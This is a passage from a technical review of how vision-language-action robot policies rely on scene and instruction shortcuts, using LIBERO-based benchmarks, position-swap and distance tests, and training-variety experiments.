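The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks all share one scene. Without instructions, a policy has no information about which task to do, and it would score 10% by doing the same one every time. In the other suites, the scene is usually enough to identify the task.

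High scores in this table are better evidence than low ones. OpenVLA-OFT's 98.2% on Object shows that it can succeed from the scene alone. A low score may only mean that the empty instruction disrupted the policy because it never occurred in training. A policy that can succeed without an instruction may still respond to one when it is given, as π0.5 did in most episodes of the Task-paired test.

Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, which pairs LIBERO's scenes with new instructions that can be carried out in them. Its 50 tasks include requests for objects that had only been part of the background, longer tasks with new targets, and requests for objects absent from fine-tuning. For each episode, they recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether it touched the target of the scene's original task, and which of the two tasks, if either, the robot completed. The figures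 are percentages averaged over the four suites.

| Model | Touched requested object | Touched original target | Completed the request | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

All three models completed the old task far more often than the one in the instruction. A robot that smoothly does the wrong task has the motor skill for that task, so these failures differ from ordinary clumsiness.

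Fang and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. For a movement a, an observation o and an instruction l,

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

The first factor on the right is how strongly the scene alone suggests the movement, and the second is how well the movement fits the words. Suppose the scene gives the familiar movement a probability of 0.95 and the requested one 0.05. The requested movement becomes the more likely choice only if its second factor is more than 19 times that of the familiar movement. Fine-tuning on one task per scene pushes the first factor towards certainty and gives the policy little practice in using the second. Fang and colleagues offer this as a way of thinking about the problem, and none of these models computes the two factors separately.

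Fang and colleagues tested the role of the scene by removing the original target from 15 of the tasks while keeping the new instructions. On average, the share of episodes in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. For π0.5, success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policies were therefore more capable of carrying out the new requests than the earlier results had shown. Their conclusion that the familiar object had especially attracted the policies is less certain, because even a policy that chose at random would touch the right object more often with one fewer on the table. Removing an unrelated object instead would have shown how much of the gain came from having fewer objects.

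The results for π0 also seem to conflict with those from Zhang and colleagues. π0 never went to the scene's original target in their test, but it touched that target in 63% of LIBERO-CF episodes. The difference is probably due partly to the kind of instruction. In the Task-paired test, the new request is always a sentence from training, and the model has memorised a location for it. Many LIBERO-CF requests have no memorised location, so the scene may be the only familiar cue left.

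The Object suite's target places may also contribute. Its ten tasks use only two, each shared by five tasks, so if a new request names one of the other nine targets, there is a 4 in 9 chance that the object's training place is where the scene's original target now stands. An arm that follows the words to that place touches the original target, and LIBERO-CF counts this as following the original task. The benchmark therefore shows convincingly that models don't do what the instruction asks, but it can't always show which shortcut is responsible. The recording rules also differ. LIBERO-CF counts any contact during the episode, and because a gripper can touch both objects, some of its pairs of figures add up to more than 100%.

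### Retrieving the nearest trained task

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe what an instruction shortcut would do with a sentence it has never had before. They compare two idealised policies. A grounded policy finds the thing that the instruction refers to in the current scene and acts on it. A lookup policy compares the new instruction l with each training instruction l₁, l₂ and so on, and selects

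k(l) = the j for which d(f(l), f(l_j)) is smallest,

where f turns an instruction into a list of numbers and d is the distance between two such lists. The policy then carries out the movement that went with instruction number k(l).

This rule predicts two kinds of error. If a changed instruction is still closest to the original one, the policy repeats the original task. If the change brings the instruction closer to a different training instruction, the policy does that instruction's task instead of the one requested. A scene shortcut would produce only the first kind of error.

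To see which errors occur, Chen and colleagues made targeted changes to LIBERO tasks and labelled 381 episodes of a fine-tuned π0.5 by what the arm did. The arm repeated the original task in 52% of episodes and performed another trained task in 15%. Including a few hybrids of trained movements, it followed a familiar behaviour in 69%. It did what the changed task required, or came close, in 27%, and made no coherent movement in 4%. Under the same changes, GR00T-N1.7 followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of episodes and was correct or nearly correct in 14%.

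When asked to put a plate on the cabinet, for example, π0.5 could pick up the bowl instead and place it there neatly, as it had in training. The Goal suite provides the clearest evidence that words were responsible. π0.5 often switched from one trained task to another in this suite, and because all the tasks share one scene, the scene can't have selected the new task. For 45 of these switches, Chen and colleagues used a standard measure of word overlap to try to predict which of the ten tasks the arm would perform. The measure gave the top rank to the task the arm performed in 22 cases, compared with the four or five expected from guessing. A comparison based on the model's internal state did so in 34, which suggests that the distance in the formula involves more than shared words.

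In the Long suite, π0.5 usually repeated the original task. This result is harder to interpret because the scene and the nearest instruction both still matched that task.

The labels depend on human judgement, but a second person labelled 117 of the episodes and mostly agreed about which ones followed a familiar behaviour (κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The 69% applies only to this set of changes, which the researchers chose in order to provoke errors. It also includes two kinds of change for which the familiar behaviour can still be right, such as moving the target by 10 cm. Without those, the share is 87% of 291 episodes. Chen and colleagues use "retrieval-like" to describe how the movement looks and make no claim about how the network produced it.

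π0.5 followed the target when it was shifted 10 cm, so it can't have been replaying fixed coordinates. But when the target was swapped with another object, the arm often went to the target's old place and acted on whatever object was there. Chen and colleagues then combined the two changes, swapping the objects and shifting the one that now stood in the target's old place. In all nine episodes, the arm followed this wrong object to its shifted position. A policy would behave this way if it went to a stored place and adjusted to whatever object was there. Nine episodes is a small sample, but the result explains how a policy can respond to both the words and the images and still pick up the wrong object.

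Which words varied in training also matters. Every instruction in the Spatial suite asks for a bowl, so a policy can learn those tasks without attending to the word "bowl". When Chen and colleagues changed the name of the object, π0.5 still picked up the bowl. When they named a new destination, it put the bowl in the original place in 29 of 30 episodes.

### When the scene no longer gives the task away

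If scene shortcuts arise because each scene has only one task, an obvious remedy is to train on scenes that have many. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea and shows what remains of the problem when the scene alone is no longer enough to identify the task.

They measure the problem with scene entropy, the average uncertainty about the task that remains once the initial scene is known. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, then

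H = Σ (K_s / K) · log₂ K_s,

where K_s is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. A scene with one task contributes nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0. The four LIBERO suites together come to 0.88 bits. Nearly all of this is from the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene, since a quarter of log₂ 10 is already 0.83. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six groups, four of which contain 16 tasks each, and its entropy is 3.78 bits.

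The benchmark's intent score measures whether the policy attempts the correct thing at each stage of a task. A separate score measures execution. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on 3,750 demonstrations and tested each on layouts seen in training, on layouts with object positions swapped, and on new combinations of familiar words. The table gives intent scores in per cent for some of the models on two kinds of task. In "relations" tasks, phrases such as "to the left of" identify one of several similar objects. "Attributes" tasks use colour, size and shape.

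| Model | Relations, trained layout | Relations, exchanged positions | Attributes, trained layout | Attributes, exchanged positions | Attributes, new word combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 |
| π0.5, empty instruction | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 |
| π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 77.5 | 36.3 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 70.9 | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| X-VLA | 76.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 6.8 | 38.7 |

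The row with an empty instruction shows that the design works, because the policy needs the instruction to succeed. Without words, π0.5 kept more than half of its success on LIBERO, but here its intent score on trained layouts drops from nearly 100% to about 16%. This reliance on the instruction didn't make the policy locate the object, however. On the relations tasks, π0 went from 98.2% to zero when the objects changed places and the words stayed the same. Such a policy may well be using the sentence as a label for a stored movement. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that the models treat instructions as "shallow task identifiers".

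The score of zero is as informative as the 5% in the coffee task, because a policy that was merely confused would sometimes have chosen the right object. Four other models, including GR00T-N1.6 and X-VLA, also scored above 70% on the trained layout and zero after the exchange. OpenVLA-OFT scored zero too, but this means little because it scored only 9.8% before the exchange.

GR00T-N1.6 scored 100% on "top" and "bottom" in the coffee task, where each word kept its trained movement. On tasks with phrases like "to the left of", which can refer to a different place once the objects have moved, the same model chose correctly in none of the episodes. The model was fine-tuned on different data in the two studies, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the second result supports the interpretation that the model scored 100% by memorising a movement for each word.

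In RoboFollow's attributes tasks, π0 kept an intent score of 77.5% when coloured objects changed places, although it never reached the moved object in the position swap on LIBERO. A model's reliance on a shortcut therefore depends on whether the shortcut was enough to fit the fine-tuning data, and perhaps on how easy the objects are to tell apart, since RoboFollow deliberately uses simple ones. On these tasks, π0's score still fell to 36.3% when the instructions combined familiar words in new ways and the layout stayed the same.

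## How far does success fall when objects move?

The tests in the last section record where the arm goes when the words, the scene and the object no longer agree. They do not measure how much a model's success rate drops in a new layout, or how far an object has to move before relying on a stored location becomes a problem. The best-known figures come from LIBERO-PRO, in which Zhou and colleagues change one component of LIBERO's tasks at a time and report that success falls from over 90% to zero. Success does fall that far for some models and some changes, but the size of the drop depends heavily on what moves and by how many centimetres, and one column of zeros probably results from how people run the test.

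### Five changes to a task

LIBERO-PRO consists of five tests, described here in the earlier notation, T = (l, e, G) with e = (W, O, R₀). A prime marks the component that changes.

| Test | Changed component | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Object | O′ | Colour, texture or size of the objects |
| Position | R₀′ | Where the objects stand |
| Rewording | l′ | The wording of the instruction, with the same meaning |
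| Task | G′ | The target object or the action |
| Environment | W′ | The visual setting |

Each test covers all four suites, with 50 episodes for each task. A model therefore gets 20 scores, each from 500 episodes.

In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) examined the released files for the leaderboard's position test, the position swap. They found that it exchanges a task object's starting region with that of another object from a fixed list. Two to four objects change places, depending on the task. The table gives the percentage success rates after the swap, from the leaderboard as Singh and Kanjilal copied it in November 2026. MolmoAct and NORA are VLA models with about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively.

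| Model | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 38 | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| MolmoAct | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| NORA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

π0 and π0.5 score within a few points of each other on the ordinary benchmark. The gap is clearly wider under the swap, although even π0.5 then fails in most episodes.

Zhang and colleagues ran the position swap themselves on three suites, leaving out Long. They also recorded reach, judged as before by where the gripper first closes or, in tasks that need no grasp, by what it first touches. All figures are percentages of 500 episodes.

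| Model | Object: reach | Object: success | Goal: reach | Goal: success | Spatial: reach | Spatial: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2 | 0.6 | 29.6 | 0.0 | 85.4 | 27.6 |
| SmolVLA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 0.0 |
| π0-FAST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 4.6 | 90.0 | 29.0 |
| π0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 22.8 | 14.0 | 90.0 | 8.4 |
| π0.5 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 75.8 | 33.2 | 90.0 | 45.2 |

Both sets of results show near-zero scores on the Object suite, but they differ elsewhere. π0 succeeds in 14.0% of Goal episodes and 8.4% of Spatial episodes, compared with zero for both on the leaderboard, and π0.5's Spatial score is more than twice its leaderboard score. Each score comes from 500 episodes, so chance can't explain gaps this large. The two groups may have used different saved versions of the models or different software, so the exact leaderboard figures are less reliable than the general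 pattern.

On Spatial, three models reach the bowl in exactly 90.0% of episodes, and SmolVLA reaches it in 88.8% without completing a single task. This is probably because the swap moves the plate but not the bowl in nine of the ten tasks. The arm would then pick up the correct bowl from its usual place and put it down where the plate used to be. If so, the Spatial score mostly measures whether a policy can find a moved destination, while the Object score depends on finding a moved target, although the leaderboard uses the same name for both.

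### Why the total misleads

The leaderboard's headline figure for each model is the average of all its scores. Consider a policy that always repeats the movement it learned for a task. It would pass the object and rewording tests, because everything still stands where it did in training and the goal is the same. It would fail the position and task tests. If E is its success rate on the environment test, its total is

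(1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + E) / 5 = 0.4 + 0.2 · E,

which lies between 40% and 60%. The actual totals look very similar. The table uses averages that Singh and Kanjilal calculated, in per cent.

| Model | Object and rewording tests | Position and task tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95 | 0 | 52 |
| π0 | 90 | 0 | 44 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 11 | 53 |
| MolmoAct | 81 | 1 | 41 |
| NORA | 78 | 0 | 40 |
| X-VLA | 88 | 4 | 46 |

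OpenVLA is one point behind π0.5, even though it never succeeded on a position or task test. It makes up the difference on the environment test, where it scores 98% on Goal, 89% on Spatial and 85% on Long, but 0% on Object. According to Singh and Kanjilal, this test moves each task to the table of LIBERO's living-room scene. Five of the ten Long tasks already take place there, so the test doesn't change them. The last three models in the table have no environment scores, so their totals average four tests instead of five and aren't comparable with the others.

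Zhou and colleagues call the models' stability on the object and rewording tests illusory and attribute it largely to overfitting. But a policy that found the ketchup in the image would also succeed when the sentence was reworded and the ketchup stayed in place. These two tests, which make up two fifths of the total, therefore can't distinguish a policy that finds the object from one that has overfitted.

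### An old instruction for a new goal

In the leaderboard's task column, π0.5 averages about 1%, and OpenVLA and π0 score zero on every suite. Singh and Kanjilal found another explanation for these scores in the released code, so the scores may not mean that the models almost never do anything except the original task.

A LIBERO task file contains the instruction as text, and its name spells out the same instruction. The rewording and task tests change the text but keep the file name. The benchmark's loader takes the instruction from the file name, and the usual evaluation scripts pass it to the policy. With those scripts, the rewording test is the same as the ordinary LIBERO test, and the task test checks for a new goal while the policy still receives the old instruction. If the new goal is to put the milk in the basket but the policy receives the instruction about ketchup, a policy that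 follows instructions perfectly will score zero.

Zhou and colleagues' definition has the same gap. They write the task test as (l, e, G′), with a new goal but the original request, l. This is probably shorthand, since the test is meant to change the request, but as written it describes the faulty run exactly.

The project's maintainers recommend reading the instruction from the task file's text instead. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which source each leaderboard entry had used, but they cite an independent rerun of π0.5, posted in a discussion thread on the project's code page. With instructions from the file names, the rerun's total was 54%, close to the leaderboard's 53%, and its task average was 4%. With instructions from the task files' text, the task average rose to 26%. The success rates below are in per cent.

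| π0.5 on the task test | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rerun with the new instruction | 22 | 53 | 10 | 18 | 26 |

The rerun was reported in a discussion thread, without peer review, and Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat it. But results from Zhang and colleagues support it. When they gave the policies the changed instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 29.6% of episodes on the Goal, Spatial and Object suites, close to the 28% average of the thread's figures for those suites. π0 succeeded in 24.7%, while the leaderboard lists zero for it on each of the three.

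So the zeros in the task column are poor evidence that models ignore instructions, though the corrected scores are still low. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 went first to the requested object in only 44.6% of episodes, which fits the instruction and scene shortcuts described earlier. The fault can't have affected the position scores, because the position swap leaves the instruction unchanged. According to the same thread, π0.5 still scored 96% when it received the paraphrases, so the fault wasn't hiding a weakness in its response to rewording.

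### Success by distance

The distance objects move in a position swap depends on which two trade places and can't be adjusted, so the result is a single number per suite. LIBERO-PRO also includes a graded test, which is not on the leaderboard. It covers only the Object suite and shifts the target object a fixed distance along one axis of the table.

Zhou and colleagues plotted success on the graded test against distance in undefined "units". The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, which puts these limits at 14 cm and 28 cm. They then ran the official LIBERO version of π0.5 for 200 episodes at every level of the test.

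| Shift | Success along x (%) | Success along y (%) | Impossible episodes (x / y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 / 0 |
| 7 cm | 91.0 | 92.0 | 0 / 0 |
| 14 cm | 59.5 | 61.0 | 0 / 0 |
| 21 cm | 39.5 | 18.5 | 0 / 0 |
| 28 cm | 10.5 | 7.0 | 0 / 20 |
| 35 cm | 0 | 0 | 100 / 100 |

The decline is gradual and far larger than the margin of error, which is at most 7 points for each percentage. Success falls to one half at about 17 cm along x and 16 cm along y, based on linear interpolation between the measured points.

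π0.5 succeeds nine times out of ten when objects move 7 cm, so it can't just be replaying fixed coordinates, the simplest form of memorisation. The start states in the Object suite spread over less than 2 cm, and the hand-written controller that Allada and colleagues tested never succeeded when its stored grasp point was off by 4 cm. π0.5 must be using the cameras to correct its movement.

That correction doesn't require the policy to find the ketchup by name. A policy that goes to a stored place and then adjusts to whatever object is nearby would also do well at 7 cm and poorly at 28 cm. So would a policy that locates the named object but still goes to the stored place when the object is far from it. We can't tell from success rates alone which kind of policy produced the curve.

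The graded test also does not show whether a swap is harder because the wrong object is in the target's old place. In the same runs, π0.5 succeeded in 19.5% of swap episodes on the Object suite, close to its 18.5% for a 21 cm shift along y but about half its 39.5% for the same shift along x. Measuring the other object's effect would require moving the target the same distance with and without something in its old place.

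The last column of the table matters for reading the far end of the curve, where no policy can succeed in some of the tasks. At 35 cm along x, the object starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. For shifts along y, the files remove anything that overlaps the object's new position, including the basket in one task at 28 cm and in four tasks at 35 cm. The file for one more task at 35 cm doesn't load.

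Excluding the impossible episodes barely changes the result for π0.5, which rises from 7.0% to 7.8% at 28 cm along y and stays at zero at 35 cm. The change is large for RageVLA, a stronger policy that Singh and Kanjilal trained on rearranged layouts. Its success rate at 35 cm along x rises from 44.5% to 83%.

Zhang and colleagues provide a second measurement by distance, on the Goal suite. They moved the bowl, cream cheese and wine bottle to six new positions each and left the original positions empty. The table shows reach and success as percentages.

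| Model | Reach: under 20 cm | Reach: 20–30 cm | Reach: over 30 cm | Success: under 20 cm | Success: 20–30 cm | Success: over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 | 47.5 | 57.5 | 6 |
| π0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

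π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 reach the object less often as the distance increases. The other three models almost never reach it even in the nearest group, so their rates have little room to fall. These scenes had no other object at the old location, so a model can fail even without a wrong object there to pick up.

Success follows distance less closely. π0.5 always reaches the nearby objects but completes only 47.5% of those tasks, so its failures there come after the gripper has closed on the right object. At 20–30 cm it completes 57.5%, which is higher than its reach rate. This is possible because reach counts only the first time the gripper closes, and an arm that first closes in the wrong place can recover. But the two nearer groups have just four scenes each, with ten episodes per scene, so one awkward position could move a group's score by up to 25 points. I wouldn't expect the order of these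 two success rates to hold in a larger test.

### A milder layout test

LIBERO-Plus also has a layout test, but success falls much less on it. Zhang and colleagues ran six models on both benchmarks, and the table gives the success rates in per cent. The models' developers reported the figures for ordinary LIBERO, except for π0.5, and the position-swap figures are averages over Object, Goal and Spatial.

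| Model | Ordinary LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus layout | Position swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 72.6 | 9.4 |
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 73.2 | 5.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 74.3 | 11.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 76.9 | 7.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 85.8 | 31.7 |

π0 loses about a fifth of its success on LIBERO-Plus and more than nine tenths after a position swap, so "collapse" fairly describes the last column but not the one before it.

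The two tests move different things. The "layout" test by Fei and colleagues combines two kinds of change. One adds unfamiliar objects from a set of 416 and leaves the target where it was. The other shifts and turns the target at random but keeps its relations to other objects, so a bowl next to the cookie box stays next to it. Their specification gives no range in centimetres for these shifts. A memorized target location is still correct after the first kind of change, and after the second the target may remain close enough for the policy to adjust. After a position swap, the memorized location is wrong and another object is there.

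Averaging the two kinds of layout change understates the effect of moving the target. Fei and colleagues found that additional objects barely affected several models, including π0, while moving the target lowered success significantly. They conclude that the models rely on remembered positions. But averaging can't explain the whole gap between the benchmarks. If half of the layout episodes only added objects, and this didn't lower π0.5's success at all, the model would still succeed in about 75% of the other half.

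LIBERO-Plus is also harder than a random sample of such changes, because Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of their baseline models had solved. This makes the high scores more impressive, but not every model scored well. On the unfiltered tasks, UniVLA, another VLA model, fell from 95.2% to 34.3% under layout changes, and OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 31.6%. The paper's most striking figure, a fall from 95% to below 30%, refers to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose, not to moved objects.

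### Newer models

The newest VLA models, including GR00T-N1.7 and MolmoAct2 (the successor to MolmoAct), were missing from the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard when it was copied in November 2026. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger benchmark from the same group, tests both. It applies 22 changes before an episode starts and 20 while it is running, and covers 17 policies but only eight tasks, two from each suite.

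The three changes that concern layout most directly are moving the object to be picked up, moving the receiver (the plate, basket or other destination), and moving the object after the episode has started. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites. LingBot-VA is a world-action model, a type of policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change.

| Model | No change | Object moved | Receiver moved | Object moved during the episode |
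|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| X-VLA | 95.0 | 22.5 | 4.6 | 12.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 90.4 | 37.9 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 60.4 | 56.7 | 52.5 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 72.5 | 62.5 | 49.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 73.3 | 64.2 | 50.4 |

MolmoAct2 and LingBot-VA do much better than OpenVLA and π0, but neither beats π0.5 when the object has been moved before the start. A high score with the object in its usual place still predicts little about success after it moves. X-VLA and π0.5 score within two points of each other when the object hasn't moved, but π0.5 succeeds three times as often when it has.

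These numbers don't show that π0.5 has improved since its 8% to 38% on the position swap, because the tasks are different and this benchmark changes an object's pose instead of exchanging two objects. Each suite also has only two tasks, so one difficult task strongly affects the suite's result. MolmoAct2 succeeds in every Object episode with a moved target but in only 41.7% of the Long ones. OpenVLA and π0 start at about 64%, well below their published LIBERO scores, so not all of their failures here come from the layout.

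In ASPIRE, a very different kind of system, a language model writes a robot program for each task and debugs it on practice layouts. Singh and Kanjilal note that ASPIRE reports high success on LIBERO-PRO's original position and task tests. Its scores don't belong in the same ranking because it also uses depth and segmentation data and its own layouts, but they suggest that the tasks are feasible for a system that works from measured positions.

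### Is it fair to expect extrapolation?

One view is that the low scores on LIBERO-PRO reflect the training data, which has 50 nearly identical demonstrations per task. On this view, a policy that has only fetched the soup from one spot has no evidence about what to do when the soup is somewhere else, so LIBERO-PRO requires extrapolation that no learning method could guarantee. The objection from Jiang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, rests on the same reasoning.

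But developers pretrain VLA models on large, varied datasets so that fine-tuning doesn't have to cover every case. π0 and π0.5 started from the same vision-language model and learned LIBERO from the same demonstrations, but only π0.5 had substantial success on the Object suite after the objects moved. The difference therefore came from something before the LIBERO fine-tuning.

When Zhang and colleagues ran the position swap on all ten Object tasks, the five models other than π0.5 usually went to the wrong object, first closing the gripper at the requested object's old place in 466 to 496 of 500 episodes. This shows that the models relied on a shortcut, but not whether the model or its training data is at fault, because a policy that never had a reason to learn anything else would be expected to do the same.

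I think the objection succeeds against one claim by Zhou and colleagues, that scores above 90% "largely reflect rote memorization". Failure on a new layout shows that success on the old one doesn't carry over, but not how the policy achieved that success, and π0.5's 91% at 7 cm is hard to reconcile with rote replay. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, by the same group, is more careful. It describes similar failures and states that they do not by themselves establish memorisation as the cause.

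The objection fails as a defence of the ordinary LIBERO score. If nobody should expect a policy trained on LIBERO to find soup that has moved, a score of 97% is no evidence that it can. Zhou and colleagues mainly criticise people for treating the score as such evidence. They call LIBERO the field's "common currency" and argue that its results influence which directions researchers pursue.

How much extrapolation it is reasonable to expect also depends on the distance. Someone putting a can back on a table could easily miss its old place by 14 cm, and at that distance π0.5 already fails in two out of five episodes. A robot for ordinary homes would have to do better. But in half of the episodes at 35 cm along x, the can is beyond the arm's reach, and those failures shouldn't count against a policy.

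## Does varied training data remove the shortcuts?

A policy can learn LIBERO's 50 nearly identical demonstrations per task without locating the target object in the image, so the narrow data could be the whole reason policies fail when objects move. If so, training on varied layouts should fix the problem. To test this, Emukpere and colleagues retrained two models at four levels of variety in object placement. They tested each policy on new layouts from the same range as its training layouts, so extrapolation can't explain the failures.

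### Four levels of placement variety

An apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker stand on a simulated table, and the instruction names one of them. At the three lower levels, each object has its own region, which grows from level to level. At the highest level, any object can stand anywhere in the 35 by 50 cm workspace. To get enough demonstrations, the researchers trained a separate agent by trial and error, gave it the exact object positions from the simulator, and kept its successful episodes.

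The table shows the results as percentages, from 100 episodes per row. Reach again means the gripper finished within 5 cm of the requested object.

| Model | Region per object | Demonstrations | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 × 6 cm | similar to LIBERO | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm | 500 | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm | 1,000 | 42 | 54 | 100 |
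| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm | 1,000 | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm | 5,000 | 48 | 55 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | whole workspace | 10,000 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | whole workspace | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm | 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm | 5,000 | 18 | 22 | 67 |
| π0.5 | whole workspace | 10,000 | 4 | 13 | 11 |
| π0.5 | whole workspace | 100,000 | 6 | 15 | 16 |

In the paper's main comparison, SmolVLA's success rate is 90% at the lowest level, then 37%, 41% and 2% at successively harder levels. The two middle figures are too close to tell apart with 100 episodes each. The harder levels had more demonstrations, so the decline isn't due to a smaller dataset. π0.5, which the researchers ran only at the two hardest levels, succeeds 10% and 6% of the time. At the hardest level, however, π0.5 was trained on 100,000 demonstrations and SmolVLA on 10,000. With equal numbers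 of demonstrations, π0.5 leads by 4% to 2% at 10,000 and by 6% to 1% at 100,000.

At the highest level, no object has a usual place for the policies to memorise. Varied data removed this shortcut, but the policies didn't learn to find the object instead.

### Do the grasping skills survive?

In Emukpere and colleagues' figures for the middle levels, the policies seem to keep the link between the word and the object but lose the skill of grasping, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes. With 500 demonstrations and 8 by 12 cm regions, SmolVLA finishes near the requested object in 93% of episodes but grasps anything in only 48%. It fails in 63 episodes, and in at least 45 of them the gripper ends up beside the right object without having grasped anything. The pattern is even clearer with π0.5. At the 12 by 16 cm level with 1,000 demonstrations, it grasps something in 11 episodes,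 and in 10 of those it finishes with the object named in the instruction.

Memorising the regions can't fully explain the high reach scores either. If objects are equally likely to stand anywhere in their regions, a gripper that always went to the centre of the correct region would finish within 5 cm of the object in about 73% of episodes at the 8 by 12 cm level and 41% at the 12 by 16 cm level. (The figures would be 79% and 53% if the middle object stays fixed, as it does at the lowest level.) SmolVLA scored 93% and 100%, so it must have used the cameras to correct its aim. It is unclear whether it checked the object's identity, because each region held only one kind of object.

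When objects can be anywhere in the workspace, both measures collapse. SmolVLA's reach rate is 4%, which is what a gripper would score by stopping at a random point. Its grasp-anything rate of 12% is higher than its 2% success rate, but it still grasps nothing in about seven out of eight episodes, so it has kept little of its grasping skill. Emukpere and colleagues describe smooth, confident motions towards seemingly arbitrary places, so the model has kept mostly the general form of the movement.

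They also varied the number of objects. With only one object on the table, SmolVLA reached it in 38% of episodes and succeeded in 15%, so picking the wrong object can't explain most of those failures. With two objects, the reach rate dropped to 4%. A policy that could find objects but couldn't tell them apart would have reached the right one in about 19% of episodes, so the second object disrupted more than target selection. The researchers' view that failures in crowded scenes "stem from target selection rather than execution" is therefore only a partial explanation.

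### Ten times more demonstrations

Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 at the highest level made no clear difference to either model's success, and Emukpere and colleagues infer that scarce data is not the main limitation. The training schedule weakens this inference because the amount of training stayed the same. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 128 samples, or 3.84 million samples in total. Each demonstration has 50 time steps, so the larger dataset contains 5 million samples. The policies therefore trained for less than one pass over the larger dataset, compared with nearly eight over the smaller one.

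For π0.5, the researchers also froze the vision-language backbone and trained only the action head, which limits how far the model can adapt its visual features to a new task. The results show that adding data to a short training run isn't enough, but they don't show what longer training, or training the whole model, would achieve.

### Variety that leaves a cue in place

In another experiment, Emukpere and colleagues withheld some pairings of objects and regions from training. They kept the small 4 by 6 cm regions but let each object appear in three of the five during training, then tested with it in one of the other two.

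On practised pairings, SmolVLA reached the requested object in every episode and succeeded in 44%. On withheld pairings, it reached the object in 2% of episodes and never succeeded, although the arm still grasped something in 31%. The results on practised pairings show that the policy used the image, since the word alone only narrowed the object's location to three places. But on withheld pairings it did much worse than a random choice among the five regions, which would have reached the object about 20% of the time. SmolVLA seems to have learned a set of permitted places for each word and used the image only to choose among them.

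Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, offer an explanation of why partial variety can fail. They are concerned with collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million robot episodes from many separately recorded datasets. If one dataset pairs one camera viewpoint with one set of tasks and another dataset pairs a different viewpoint with different tasks, the viewpoint becomes a clue to the task. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they measure the link between task and viewpoint as

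I = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, in bits. A value of 1 means that the viewpoint gives the task away completely, and 0 means that the two are independent. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and I is 1. With five equally common tasks per dataset and still one viewpoint, C is 2 · log₂ 5, or about 4.6, and I falls to 0.46.

The formula can make variety look more effective than it is. In the second case, the viewpoint still identifies with certainty which dataset an episode came from, and I falls only because there is more to know about the task than its dataset. The datasets have to overlap to break the link. Xing and colleagues derive a second formula in which overlap lowers the upper limit on I.

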